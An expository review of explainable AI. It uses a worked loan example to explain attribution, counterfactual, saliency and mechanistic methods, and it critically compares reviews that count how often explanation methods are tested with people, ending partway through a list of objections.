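# Open research gaps in explainable AI: tailored explanations, user testing and scalability

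## What explanation methods produce and how they are judged

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make the outputs or workings of an AI system understandable to people. The field exists because engineers train most modern AI systems instead of writing their rules by hand. They design a process that adjusts the numbers in a neural network, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs fit the training examples. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases the developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. A hospital or a bank can therefore own a model that predicts well but be unable to explain any single prediction.

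Many systems need no explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the example of sorting post by postal code. It argues that an explanation adds little when mistakes do little harm or when long use has already shown that the system works. Explanations matter when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. For example, a lender may want a fair model but be unable to list every form of unfairness in advance, so someone has to inspect how the model reaches its decisions.

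Reviews of XAI repeatedly report three gaps. Researchers seldom design explanations for particular users or purposes, seldom test them on people, and have demonstrated many methods only on small systems. How serious each gap is depends partly on what counts as an explanation, which varies considerably between methods.

### One loan application

In a hypothetical example, a lender uses a model to score applicants and approves anyone who scores 0.50 or more. The average score is 0.60. One applicant earns £40,000, owes £24,000 and has spent two years in her job. She scores 0.30, so the lender turns her down.

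A feature attribution measures how much an input feature moved the output up or down. For this applicant, the attributions are +0.10 for income, -0.32 for debt and -0.08 for years employed. They add up to -0.30, the difference between her score and the average score. She learns that debt lowered her score the most and that income raised it, but not how much debt she would have to repay.

A counterfactual explanation answers that question by stating what change to the input would have changed the output. If she had owed £14,000 instead of £24,000, her score would have been 0.50 and the lender would have approved the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of a borrower who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have needed £45,000 to get it. Their ideal counterfactual changes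 as little as possible, but they concede that the smallest change is not always the most useful and that several counterfactuals may help a person more than one. The applicant who owed £24,000 would also have reached 0.50 with an income of £60,000, and only she knows whether a raise of £20,000 is more realistic than repaying £10,000. The lender can give her both counterfactuals without disclosing the model's internal workings, which matters to a company with trade secrets.

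The lender could also show her the case of a similar earlier borrower, who had £39,000 of income, £25,000 of debt and two years in work, and who fell behind on the repayments. People find such comparisons easy to follow, but she can't tell from the case alone which similarities affected the decision.

All three of these are post-hoc explanations, computed for a model after training and without changing it. The alternative is an interpretable-by-design model, whose computation a person can read. Suppose the lender used a rule that starts at 0.34, adds 0.01 for every £1,000 of income, subtracts 0.02 for every £1,000 of debt, and adds 0.02 for every year employed. The applicant could check the sum herself (0.34 + 0.40 - 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.30) and work out her own counterfactuals from it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation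 of a simple model is the model itself. But the rule has to be short, because nobody can take in a formula with a thousand weights. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that no interpretable-by-design version is known for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so post-hoc methods are often the only ones available.

### The main methods

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. It returns a short list of features and their weights. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of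 fatigue as evidence against it. The list describes how the model behaves only for that patient and very similar ones.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, produces attributions like those in the loan example. It writes the output as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, where φ₀ is the average prediction and each further φ belongs to one feature; for the applicant, 0.30 = 0.60 + 0.10 - 0.32 - 0.08. The method averages each feature's effect over every possible order of revealing the features. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores meets three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this proof applies only after someone has chosen how to define the model's output when some features are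 unknown, and that the choice affects the scores. Two competent analysts can therefore get different SHAP scores for the same loan.

For images, explanation methods usually produce a saliency map, a picture of the input that is brightest where the pixels matter most. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed one by measuring how sharply the score for a class such as "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM instead uses a late layer of the network and produces a coarser heat map of the regions that raised the score (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

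People seldom think in pixels, so concept-based methods explain a model in terms of concepts people use. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents TCAV, which lets a user define a concept, such as stripes, with a few dozen example pictures. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates those pictures from random ones. It then reports the share of zebra photographs whose "zebra" score would rise if the internal activity moved slightly in that direction. Any random set of pictures also yields a direction, so the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and discard concepts with inconsistent scores.

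Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal representations and computations. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as reverse engineering: researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Single neurons make poor parts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the internal activity as a few active features that people may be able to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, sets a stricter standard for these explanations than for most others. It requires causal tests as well as observation: researchers must change a part and check whether the output changes as predicted. This work can reveal mechanisms that nobody would have thought to look for. One small network that had learned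 clock arithmetic did it with Fourier transforms, a technique from signal analysis, whereas a person would take the remainder.

Some studies in this field concern reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. An agent's policy is the learned rule that assigns an action to every situation. A policy is harder to explain than a loan score in that the reason for an action may lie in the future. For example, a delivery robot may turn left because it will need a charging point ten minutes later.

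### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any of these explanations can be judged on its faithfulness and its plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made the standard case for distinguishing the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

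The loan example shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Suppose the refusal letter gives the applicant's short time in her job as the reason. A loan officer would find that convincing, and she might too, but debt lowered her score four times as much. The letter is plausible but unfaithful, and it will lead her to wait a few years when she should be repaying debt. Now suppose the model subtracts 0.08 from another applicant's score for twenty years with one employer, because of a quirk in its training data. An attribution that lists "years employed: -0.08" is faithful, but the loan officer will think it absurd. This is the explanation the lender most needs to see, because it exposes a fault in the model.

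The difference is especially important for language models, since they can write fluent reasons for their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives an example in which a model judges whether a sentence about the footballer David Silva taking a throw-in is plausible. When the two answer options are in one order, the model says the sentence is plausible and adds that throw-ins are a common part of football. When the options are swapped, it says the sentence is implausible because midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Each reason would be acceptable on its own, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that changed.

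Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

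Faithfulness therefore has to be tested indirectly, for example by deleting the words an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can vary with the task and the model. The tests are still worth running because they can reveal problems that are not visible in the explanations themselves. Kim and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others in which saliency maps from a network with randomised weights resembled those from the trained network. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs.

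How much plausibility should count is less settled. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, because a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not be persuaded to accept it. Agarwal and colleagues instead hold that the right balance between plausibility and faithfulness depends on the use, with faithfulness indispensable in areas such as medical diagnosis. Moshkovitz and colleagues regard faithfulness as usually necessary but rarely sufficient. For example, a counterfactual that required the applicant to be ten years younger could be perfectly faithful but useless to her.

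### Three levels of evaluation

Explanations need separate tests of usefulness, and most of the literature classifies these tests using a scheme from Doshi-Velez and Kim. The scheme's three levels differ in whether people take part and how closely the task resembles the real one.

At the most demanding level, real users do the real task. The lender would have loan officers decide actual applications with and without the explanations, and count how many of the model's errors they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline, which is how much an explanation from another person would have helped. These experiments give the strongest evidence but take up busy professionals' time.

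The middle level still tests people, but on simpler proxy tasks. Members of the public might see the applicant's details with the attributions and try to predict the model's score, say what would have to change for her to reach 0.50, or pick the better of two explanations. These tasks are cheaper to run and suit general questions, such as which format people grasp fastest under time pressure. But being able to predict that the model will give 0.30 does not show that someone can tell whether 0.30 is a mistake.

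The last level, functional evaluation, involves no people. The researcher computes a measure, such as the number of features the explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or measure. They also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

The first two levels together make up what the field calls user studies, which do not all measure the same thing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, sorted 97 papers with such studies by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability, or how well the person and the AI perform together. A result on one measure is weak evidence about another. An applicant may trust the lender more after reading a clear letter but understand the model no better, and whether explanations help people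 decide is a separate question.

### Who wants an explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues observed that interpretability depends on the audience, since a specialist may easily read a small probabilistic network while a layperson would prefer a few weighted features. Audiences also differ in what they can do with an explanation and how long they can spend on it.

- A developer looks for faults and can retrain the model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. LIME showed it relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion.
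- An auditor, or a lawyer in a discrimination case, cares less about one applicant than about the pattern across thousands, and may have days to study it. Attributions for a single loan are of little use here unless someone collects them in bulk.
- A doctor or loan officer has one case and perhaps a few minutes, and must decide whether to follow the model. They bring knowledge that the model lacks, but usually have no authority to retrain it. An accurate explanation can still fail them: Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a saliency map that correctly marks a breast lesion the radiologist had already found, and gives no help with the diagnosis or with what to do next.
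- The person decided about has the least access and often the most at stake. Wachter and colleagues list three things she may want: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change before she applies again. The £14,000 figure serves the last of these well. To contest the refusal she might need something else, such as evidence that the lender recorded her debt wrongly.

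## What the reviews found missing and how they counted it

*Explainable AI*, by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), was one of the earliest reviews and the smallest. They argued that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the people who would use them. They took the idea from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers designing it to suit themselves. Their evidence was what they called a light scan of the literature. According to Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, it covered 23 papers from a 2017 workshop. Four cited relevant social science, one built a model on it, and none included empirical testing.

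Workshop papers often present unfinished work, so a count of zero is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. The scan's two questions were more important than the count. They were whether researchers had drawn on what is known about how people explain things, and whether they had tested their method on people. Later reviewers have mostly studied the second question, which is much easier to answer by counting.

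### Twenty-five papers on learning agents

Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, searched four digital libraries for recent work on explaining reinforcement-learning agents and got 520 results. They removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, which left 20, then found five more by following citations. All 25 dated from 2017 to 2019.

Seventeen of the 25 papers had no user testing. Sixteen took their examples from video games, five used simple grid worlds and four used robots (some papers fell into more than one group). Only two dealt with self-driving vehicles, although the papers often mentioned them. Six papers tried their method on more than one example, but always within the same domain, such as several games.

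Wells and Bednarz describe all 25 papers as presenting "toy" examples, meaning case studies that researchers deliberately kept small. They usually did so because the number of combinations of situations and actions grows very quickly as the task gets larger. In many of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that their methods might not scale.

The user tests ranged from three experts to 191 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks. Three papers gave too little detail to tell who had taken part. The count of 17 papers without user tests is slightly uncertain, because Wells and Bednarz name nine papers with user tests, while subtracting 17 from 25 leaves eight. One paper out of 25 changes the share by four percentage points, so the evidence supports no more precise a figure than about a third of papers having some user testing.

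### Two meanings of "customised"

Wells and Bednarz also make two complaints about design. The word "customised" fits both, which makes them easy to confuse.

Researchers usually modified an existing learning algorithm or added a visualisation to it. Wells and Bednarz saw an opening for new algorithms designed to be explainable, perhaps ones that represent situations and actions in readable symbols. Their complaint is about how engineers build the system, and it would apply even if every user were identical.

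The other complaint is that most of the papers with user studies presented explanations only experts could follow, and that some gave too much information even for people who knew the domain well. Wells and Bednarz wanted explanations for laypeople and for those likely to work alongside the agent.

A developer can fix either problem without fixing the other. The lender in the earlier example could replace its model with a short, readable formula and send the same formula to loan officers, auditors and applicants. That system would be explainable from the start, but its explanations would not be tailored to each audience. Or the lender could keep its opaque model, compute SHAP scores for it, and write a different summary of the scores for each audience.

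Several other works make the complaint about audiences. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) reviewed 65 user studies and found that evaluation was too technical and focused too little on users' needs. *Towards Better User Requirements* (2022) argues that the technical detail a developer needs for debugging would overwhelm a non-expert, and that the same person may need different explanations depending on the stakes. It also objects to studies that rely on Mechanical Turk workers, who do not represent any particular domain, need or context of use.

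The reviews' claims about tailoring are mostly judgements, because few reviewers have tried to count it. Suh and colleagues scored papers only on whether they tested explanations with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 20 questions about each paper in their sample, but did not ask whether researchers had designed a method for a particular audience. Their closest question was whether a paper studied interactive explanations, and 18% did. Interactive explanations let users ask for what they want, but may still suit only one kind of user. The best available count is still the four papers in 23 that cited social science, which is a weak proxy for tailoring. The evidence that researchers seldom tailor explanations is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they seldom test them.

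### Counts from the main conferences

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, collected 606 papers published at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced an explanation method, and one in five of those 312 evaluated the method with users.

One in three of the papers Nauta and colleagues reviewed offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable and that the researchers may have picked for that reason. Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, so Nauta and colleagues wanted better measures that can be computed, and they did not regard user studies as the only remedy.

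Moshkovitz and colleagues made a similar count of more recent work, using 617 papers on explainability from three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They describe the sample as covering 2023 and 2024, though their results also include ICLR 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to help select the papers and then to answer the 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed.

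By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11% claimed to include a user study, and the share at each conference was between 9% and 11%. About 4% claimed to simulate a user study without people (a paper could do both).

The researchers checked the language model's more than 12,000 answers by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The 25 were also spread over 20 different questions, so probably only one or two concerned user studies. Errors can greatly distort the count of something rare. Even if no paper had a user study, the model would have produced the 11% figure by wrongly answering "yes" for 11% of papers. That is unlikely, because whether a paper reports a user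 study is one of the easier questions to answer from its text, but the figure is best read as "roughly one in ten".

The same count is relevant to Wells and Bednarz's complaint about algorithms. About half the papers claimed to study models that are interpretable by construction. The language model recorded only what the papers claimed, and nobody checked whether a person could understand the resulting models. If the claims are accurate, designing for explanation is now common, at least outside reinforcement learning.

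### Where the 0.7% comes from

Suh and colleagues found by far the lowest share. They spent three months with a librarian designing searches of Scopus, a large database of published papers and preprints. They left out review articles, workshop papers and anything not in English.

1. The first search found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a close equivalent, such as interpretable or transparent machine learning.
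2. A second search kept only those whose titles or abstracts also contained terms for testing with people. This left 253.
3. Three people scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic, which left 237.
4. Of the 237, 128 had evaluated an explanation with people and 109 had not.

Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%. Ashley Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

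The fourth step is the most reliable part of the study because people read the papers. They found that even among papers using the language of human testing, only 54% had tested their explanations on anyone. Some of the others described their method as explainable by design and therefore not in need of an experiment. Others compared their method's output with labels that people had produced earlier, so they used human data but nobody read an explanation.

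The second step is much weaker. To pass it, a paper needed a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The printed search terms do not include "participants" or "user study", the field's usual name for this kind of research. An abstract that said "we ran a user study with 40 participants" would not have matched. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it would also have missed a paper that described a small user study only in its final pages.

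Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, but counted all of them as untested to get the 0.7% figure. They also write that fewer than 8 in every 1,000 papers that do not mention humans provide validation with people. Their data cannot support that claim, because they did not read those papers.

Other collections of user studies suggest that the search missed many of them. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023), whose search terms did include "user study", found 220 papers with user studies up to July 2022. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607. Even a review limited to saliency maps, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found 52 publications with user studies. If the true total were near 128, these would make up about 40% of all the user studies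 in the field, which would be surprising.

If all of Pičulin's 607 papers were among the 18,254, they would make up 3.3% of the total, nearly five times Suh's figure. This is only a rough check, because the two teams searched differently and Suh and colleagues may have excluded some kinds of paper that Pičulin counted. Pičulin's search may also have missed some user studies, so the true number could be higher than 607.

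Another difficulty is that many of the 18,254 papers may mention transparent AI in the abstract without proposing an explanation method that could be tested. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022) kept 58 studies of end users from 2,896 search results, but this doesn't show that researchers tested 2% of methods, because a broad search also returns papers on other subjects. Suh and colleagues tried to correct for off-topic papers by assuming that they made up the same proportion of the 18,254 as of the 253, and the result stayed at about 0.7%. But papers that mention testing with people are probably more likely than the rest to present something testable, so the correction may be too small.

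Both problems push the estimate down. Suh and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, noting that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. That defence seems fair, since a few per cent is more believable than 0.7% for such a broad set of papers but is still low. Reading a random sample of 400 of the unread papers would give a better estimate. The sample would contain no user studies if Suh's calculation is right, and about ten if Pičulin's total is right.

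### Why the shares differ

| Review | What it counted | Share tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 workshop papers, 2017 | 0% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, 2017–2019 | about 32% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method at twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | about 20% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 explainability papers at three conferences, 2023–2025 | about 11% |
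| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers with explainability terms in the title or abstract | 0.7% |

The 0.7% and 20% figures differ mostly because the two teams used different denominators and different ways of detecting user studies. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers from selective conferences that introduced a method, and examined how each paper evaluated its method. Suh and colleagues counted every paper that used the vocabulary of explainable AI, and used a search to find the ones with user studies.

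The 20% figure does not apply to the wider literature either. If 20% of Suh's 18,254 papers had user studies, that would be about 3,650 papers, six times as many as Pičulin and colleagues analysed. Leading conferences may demand more evidence than other venues, and researchers introducing a method have more reason to include a test.

The difference between Nauta's 20% and Moshkovitz's 11% may mean that testing has become rarer, but the reviews also covered different conferences and subjects. In the newer sample, 31% of papers were about concept-based explanations and 19% about mechanistic interpretability, and some of this work aims to discover how networks operate. A missing user study is a fault only when the explanation is meant to be useful to people other than the researchers. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that promise to help stakeholders, and Suh and colleagues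 accept that a study using explanations for scientific discovery may not need broad human testing, since specialists can check the discovery itself.

Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated their count at two 2025 conferences, CVPR for computer vision and ACL for language processing, and found user studies in 19% and 20% of papers, respectively. Those shares are close to Nauta's and rest on few papers, so they do not establish a decline. The reported percentages are consistent with totals of 26 CVPR papers and 56 ACL papers on this question, which would mean five and eleven user studies.

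All of these counts can also miss user studies published separately from the paper that introduced the method, including studies by other people. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they say user studies are more common. In the review of saliency maps, the user study was the main contribution of about half the 52 publications and an addition to a technical paper in the rest.

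The absolute number of user studies is also no longer small. The collection of 220 papers contained 6 from 2018, 46 from 2020, 84 from 2021 and 60 from the first seven months of 2022. User studies can grow this quickly and remain a small share of papers if researchers publish new methods just as quickly.

The conference counts are the most relevant measure of how often a new explanation method comes with a test on people. They suggest a rate between one in ten and one in five.

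### Problems with the studies that exist

A paper can include a user study that gives little evidence of whether its explanations work. Pičulin and colleagues reviewed 607 papers and concluded that most of the user studies fell short on reproducibility, discussion of limitations, comparison with a baseline or use of placebo explanations. They also concluded that most did not closely reflect real users and conditions.

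Suppose loan officers who see a model's score and its attributions catch 60 of every 100 errors the model makes. To tell whether the attributions helped, the lender needs a baseline from a second group of officers who see only the scores. If that group also catches 60, the attributions did not help officers catch more errors, even if the officers liked them.

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but carries no information about the decision. The lender could show a third group attributions drawn at random. Seeing any reasons at all might make officers slow down and think harder, or trust the model more because its decisions appear justified. If the third group does as well as the first, the benefit came from having something to read rather than from its content. Without a placebo group, researchers can easily credit an explanation method with an effect that almost any text would have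 produced.

Reproducibility requires publishing not only the result but also the cases, the instructions, the wording of the questions and a description of the officers who took part, so that another lender can repeat the experiment. Realism depends on who takes part and what they do. Students judging invented applicants for ten minutes do not have a loan officer's experience, workload or responsibility for a bad loan.

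Pičulin and colleagues' position paper argues openly for more and better user studies, and their judgement of what counts as realistic is open to dispute. But Suh and colleagues noticed similar faults in the 128 studies that passed their own test. Thirteen of the papers did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many studies recruited college students, and some relied on two or three domain experts. The papers often did not describe the participants' expertise or report whether participants knew the researchers, which might have made their answers kinder.

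Some of the tasks were also poor. Suh and colleagues describe studies that asked little more than "Do you think this is explainable?" Others asked people to choose between the new explanation and one that was obviously worse, for instance because it contained grammatical errors. A reviewer who recorded only whether a study had a baseline would count the second kind as a success, even though its baseline was badly chosen.

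*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations* adds, as its title indicates, that researchers have not always justified their sample sizes or how broadly they generalized their results. The two faults make each other worse. Testing a saliency map on five radiologists at one hospital can reveal that it is confusing, but is too small a test to show that doctors in general understand it.

The 11% and 20% in the table count papers with any user study, including studies that asked vague questions or recruited a handful of acquaintances. The share of papers with a study that could have shown the explanation to be useless must be smaller.

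### What people who use the methods report

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of post-hoc methods. Twenty-four worked in academia and only six in industry, so the answers are better evidence about how researchers use explanations than about how hospitals or banks do. Each person described a recent project and could give more than one answer to many of the questions.

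Feature attribution was the most popular class of method, but its 24 users named 16 different techniques. Eighteen people chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented and 16 because it was popular, compared with 10 who cited rigorous research behind it.

The projects' intended audiences give some support to the complaint that researchers build explanations for people like themselves. Machine-learning researchers and practitioners were an audience for 21 projects, experts in other domains for 17, and non-experts for 10. Of the 34 respondents, 15 had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. The survey had no question about whether they had adapted the explanations for those users, so it cannot show whether tailoring would have helped.

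User studies were as uncommon in these projects as in the published papers. Only four of the 34 ran one to evaluate whether their explanations were correct. Fifteen compared explanations with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks and 12 used a quantitative measure. Eight did not evaluate correctness at all, and five of those assumed that the explanations were right because they matched expectations. That assumption can mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one, and comparing explanations with expert knowledge carries some of the same risk.

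Most respondents were nevertheless satisfied. Fifteen said the explanations had helped significantly and 11 said moderately, although 15 of the 34 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. They also cite earlier work by Kaur and others in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

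## The main views on how to close the gaps

Researchers disagree about what to do when people are satisfied with explanations they do not know how to check. Some would study users more closely. Others distrust users' satisfaction and would first settle what makes an explanation good. Some would build readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones, while others would examine how the opaque models work internally.

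A person can hold more than one of these views. Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), and she also co-wrote the paper in which Moshkovitz and colleagues call for better definitions.

### Users first

The case for starting with users depends on what counts as an explanation. Miller and colleagues open their paper with a remark by the psychologist Denis Hilton: "Someone explains something to someone." On this view, whether a list of numbers is an explanation depends on whether people understand it. The experts who understand a model best are poor judges of whether other people will understand an explanation of it, because they already know what it is supposed to convey.

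Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four findings from them.

- People ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another. In an example from Miller and colleagues, Mr Jones opened the window because he was hot. That answer is no use to someone who expected him to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.
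- People expect one or two causes and not the whole list. They tend to pick causes that are close to the event, unusual or under somebody's control.
- Statistics satisfy people less than causes do. A loan applicant who hears that most people with her level of debt fall behind on repayments will still want to know why.
- Explaining is part of a conversation. The person explaining considers what the listener already believes and leaves out what the listener doesn't need.

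A researcher cannot tell from the model alone what a person wants explained. A rejected loan applicant may want to know why the lender refused her but approved her colleague, or why it refused her this year after approving her last year, and the two questions have different answers. Contrastive questions like these can also be easier to answer, because the explanation only has to cover the difference between two cases.

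Pičulin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, arguing that explainable AI exists to meet society's needs, so user studies are key to understanding a method's value. They want researchers to rely less on functional evaluation and the AI community to give more credit for good user studies.

Miller and colleagues ask for less, since they do not think every paper needs an experiment on people and they accept proxy studies, especially for early-stage methods. Their 2017 scan also found more use of human data than later accounts suggest. Suh and colleagues reported that none of the papers in the scan included empirical testing, but its table lists four of the 14 relevant research papers (29%) as using data from human behavioural studies. That share is close to the one Wells and Bednarz found. The papers came from a reading list on the workshop's website, so they were not the unfinished work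 that workshops often attract.

The psychology behind this view also raises a problem for it. Miller and colleagues report that people judge an explanation more by its usefulness and relevance than by the probability that the cause is true, and that they prefer simple explanations to likelier ones more often than they should. From this they advise designers that, if the main goal is trust, a simpler explanation that people understand and accept may work better. But a lender that followed this advice could lead an applicant to trust a false account of why she was refused.

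### Faithfulness first

Jacovi and Goldberg consider that risk serious enough to keep people's opinions out of any test of faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reached that prediction. They write that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case of all, because the judge would have been more careful with no explanation.

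Some researchers argue that people reward explanations that seem plausible, but a plausible explanation can be unfaithful to the model. They conclude that a field that selects its methods by user approval may select ones that produce unfaithful explanations.

They also reject scoring explanations against answers that people wrote in advance. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared in the image and indicated the type of equipment. A faithful explanation would highlight that word, but it would score worse against a radiologist's markings of the lungs than an unfaithful explanation that highlighted the lungs.

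### A sanity check for saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the danger affected methods already in wide use. They reasoned that a network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a map that explains this learning should change when the weights are replaced with random numbers. A map that stays the same must be showing something other than what the network learned.

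They tried this on Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and on small classifiers trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They randomised the weights one block at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, until no learned weights remained, and recomputed the saliency maps at each stage. They then measured how similar each map was to the original, for example by checking whether the two ranked the pixels in the same order of importance. They repeated the test with only one layer randomised each time.

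In their other test, they randomised the data by shuffling the labels on the training pictures, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They then trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of those pictures. The network could do this only by memorising them, and on new pictures it did no better than guessing. An explanation that looks the same for this network as for a properly trained one cannot be about the relationship between pictures and labels. The researchers compare it to an explanation of a diagnosis that stays the same after someone has assigned the diagnoses to CT scans at random.

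Plain gradients (the method Simonyan and colleagues used) and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient method discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, and its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM to get finer detail, also failed.

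Integrated gradients had a mixed result. This method adds up the gradients over a series of versions of the picture, from a blank baseline to the full image. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks. But the signs had changed, so pixels that had counted towards "junco" could now count against it, and someone looking at the maps could easily have missed this. With the signs included, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but it stayed high when the signs were ignored.

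An edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without any training or network, helps explain why people are fooled. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, and most like those from Guided Backpropagation. A bird's outline seems a good reason to say "bird", so a viewer who sees one tends to assume the network used it.

Researchers still use these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both to systems that locate objects in a picture, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the weight test on its own design for an image classifier. The 2025 paper found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test can't establish this, because a method that turned the weights into an arbitrary pattern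 of dots would also produce a new map whenever the weights changed. The tests can rule out a method but can't show that it is faithful.

### Definitions before methods

Other tests of faithfulness do not settle the matter either, because their results can conflict. Moshkovitz and colleagues say the problem arose because researchers developed methods before agreeing on what the methods were for.

With LIME, one of their examples, someone has to choose how far the altered copies of an input may differ from the original. This choice changes the explanation, but nobody has specified what it means for the reader. Similar choices arise with sparse autoencoders. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that their 34 survey respondents named 40 different methods, and that only 11% of the papers they counted formally defined their goal. Counterfactual explanations do better on this point because they have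 a stated objective that anyone with access to the model can check.

They ask researchers to state an explanation's purpose and intended users, the properties it therefore needs, how to test for those properties, and what users will be able to do with the result. A researcher may start with any of these but has to connect it to the rest. They also ask for claims that an experiment could refute. They do not want work on new methods to stop.

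The paper lists three objections and answers each.

1. The field may be too young for foundations. Many existing methods are broken or misleading, so refining them would waste effort that researchers could spend on new ideas. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean goals and tests for future methods, and not only theorems about the present ones. This answers the objection well.
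2. Quick, unrigorous methods may help people sooner. The reply is that core principles may bring larger and more lasting advances than a series of small improvements. That is a prediction, and they give no evidence for it. Their own survey gives the objection some support, since most respondents said that explanations had helped.
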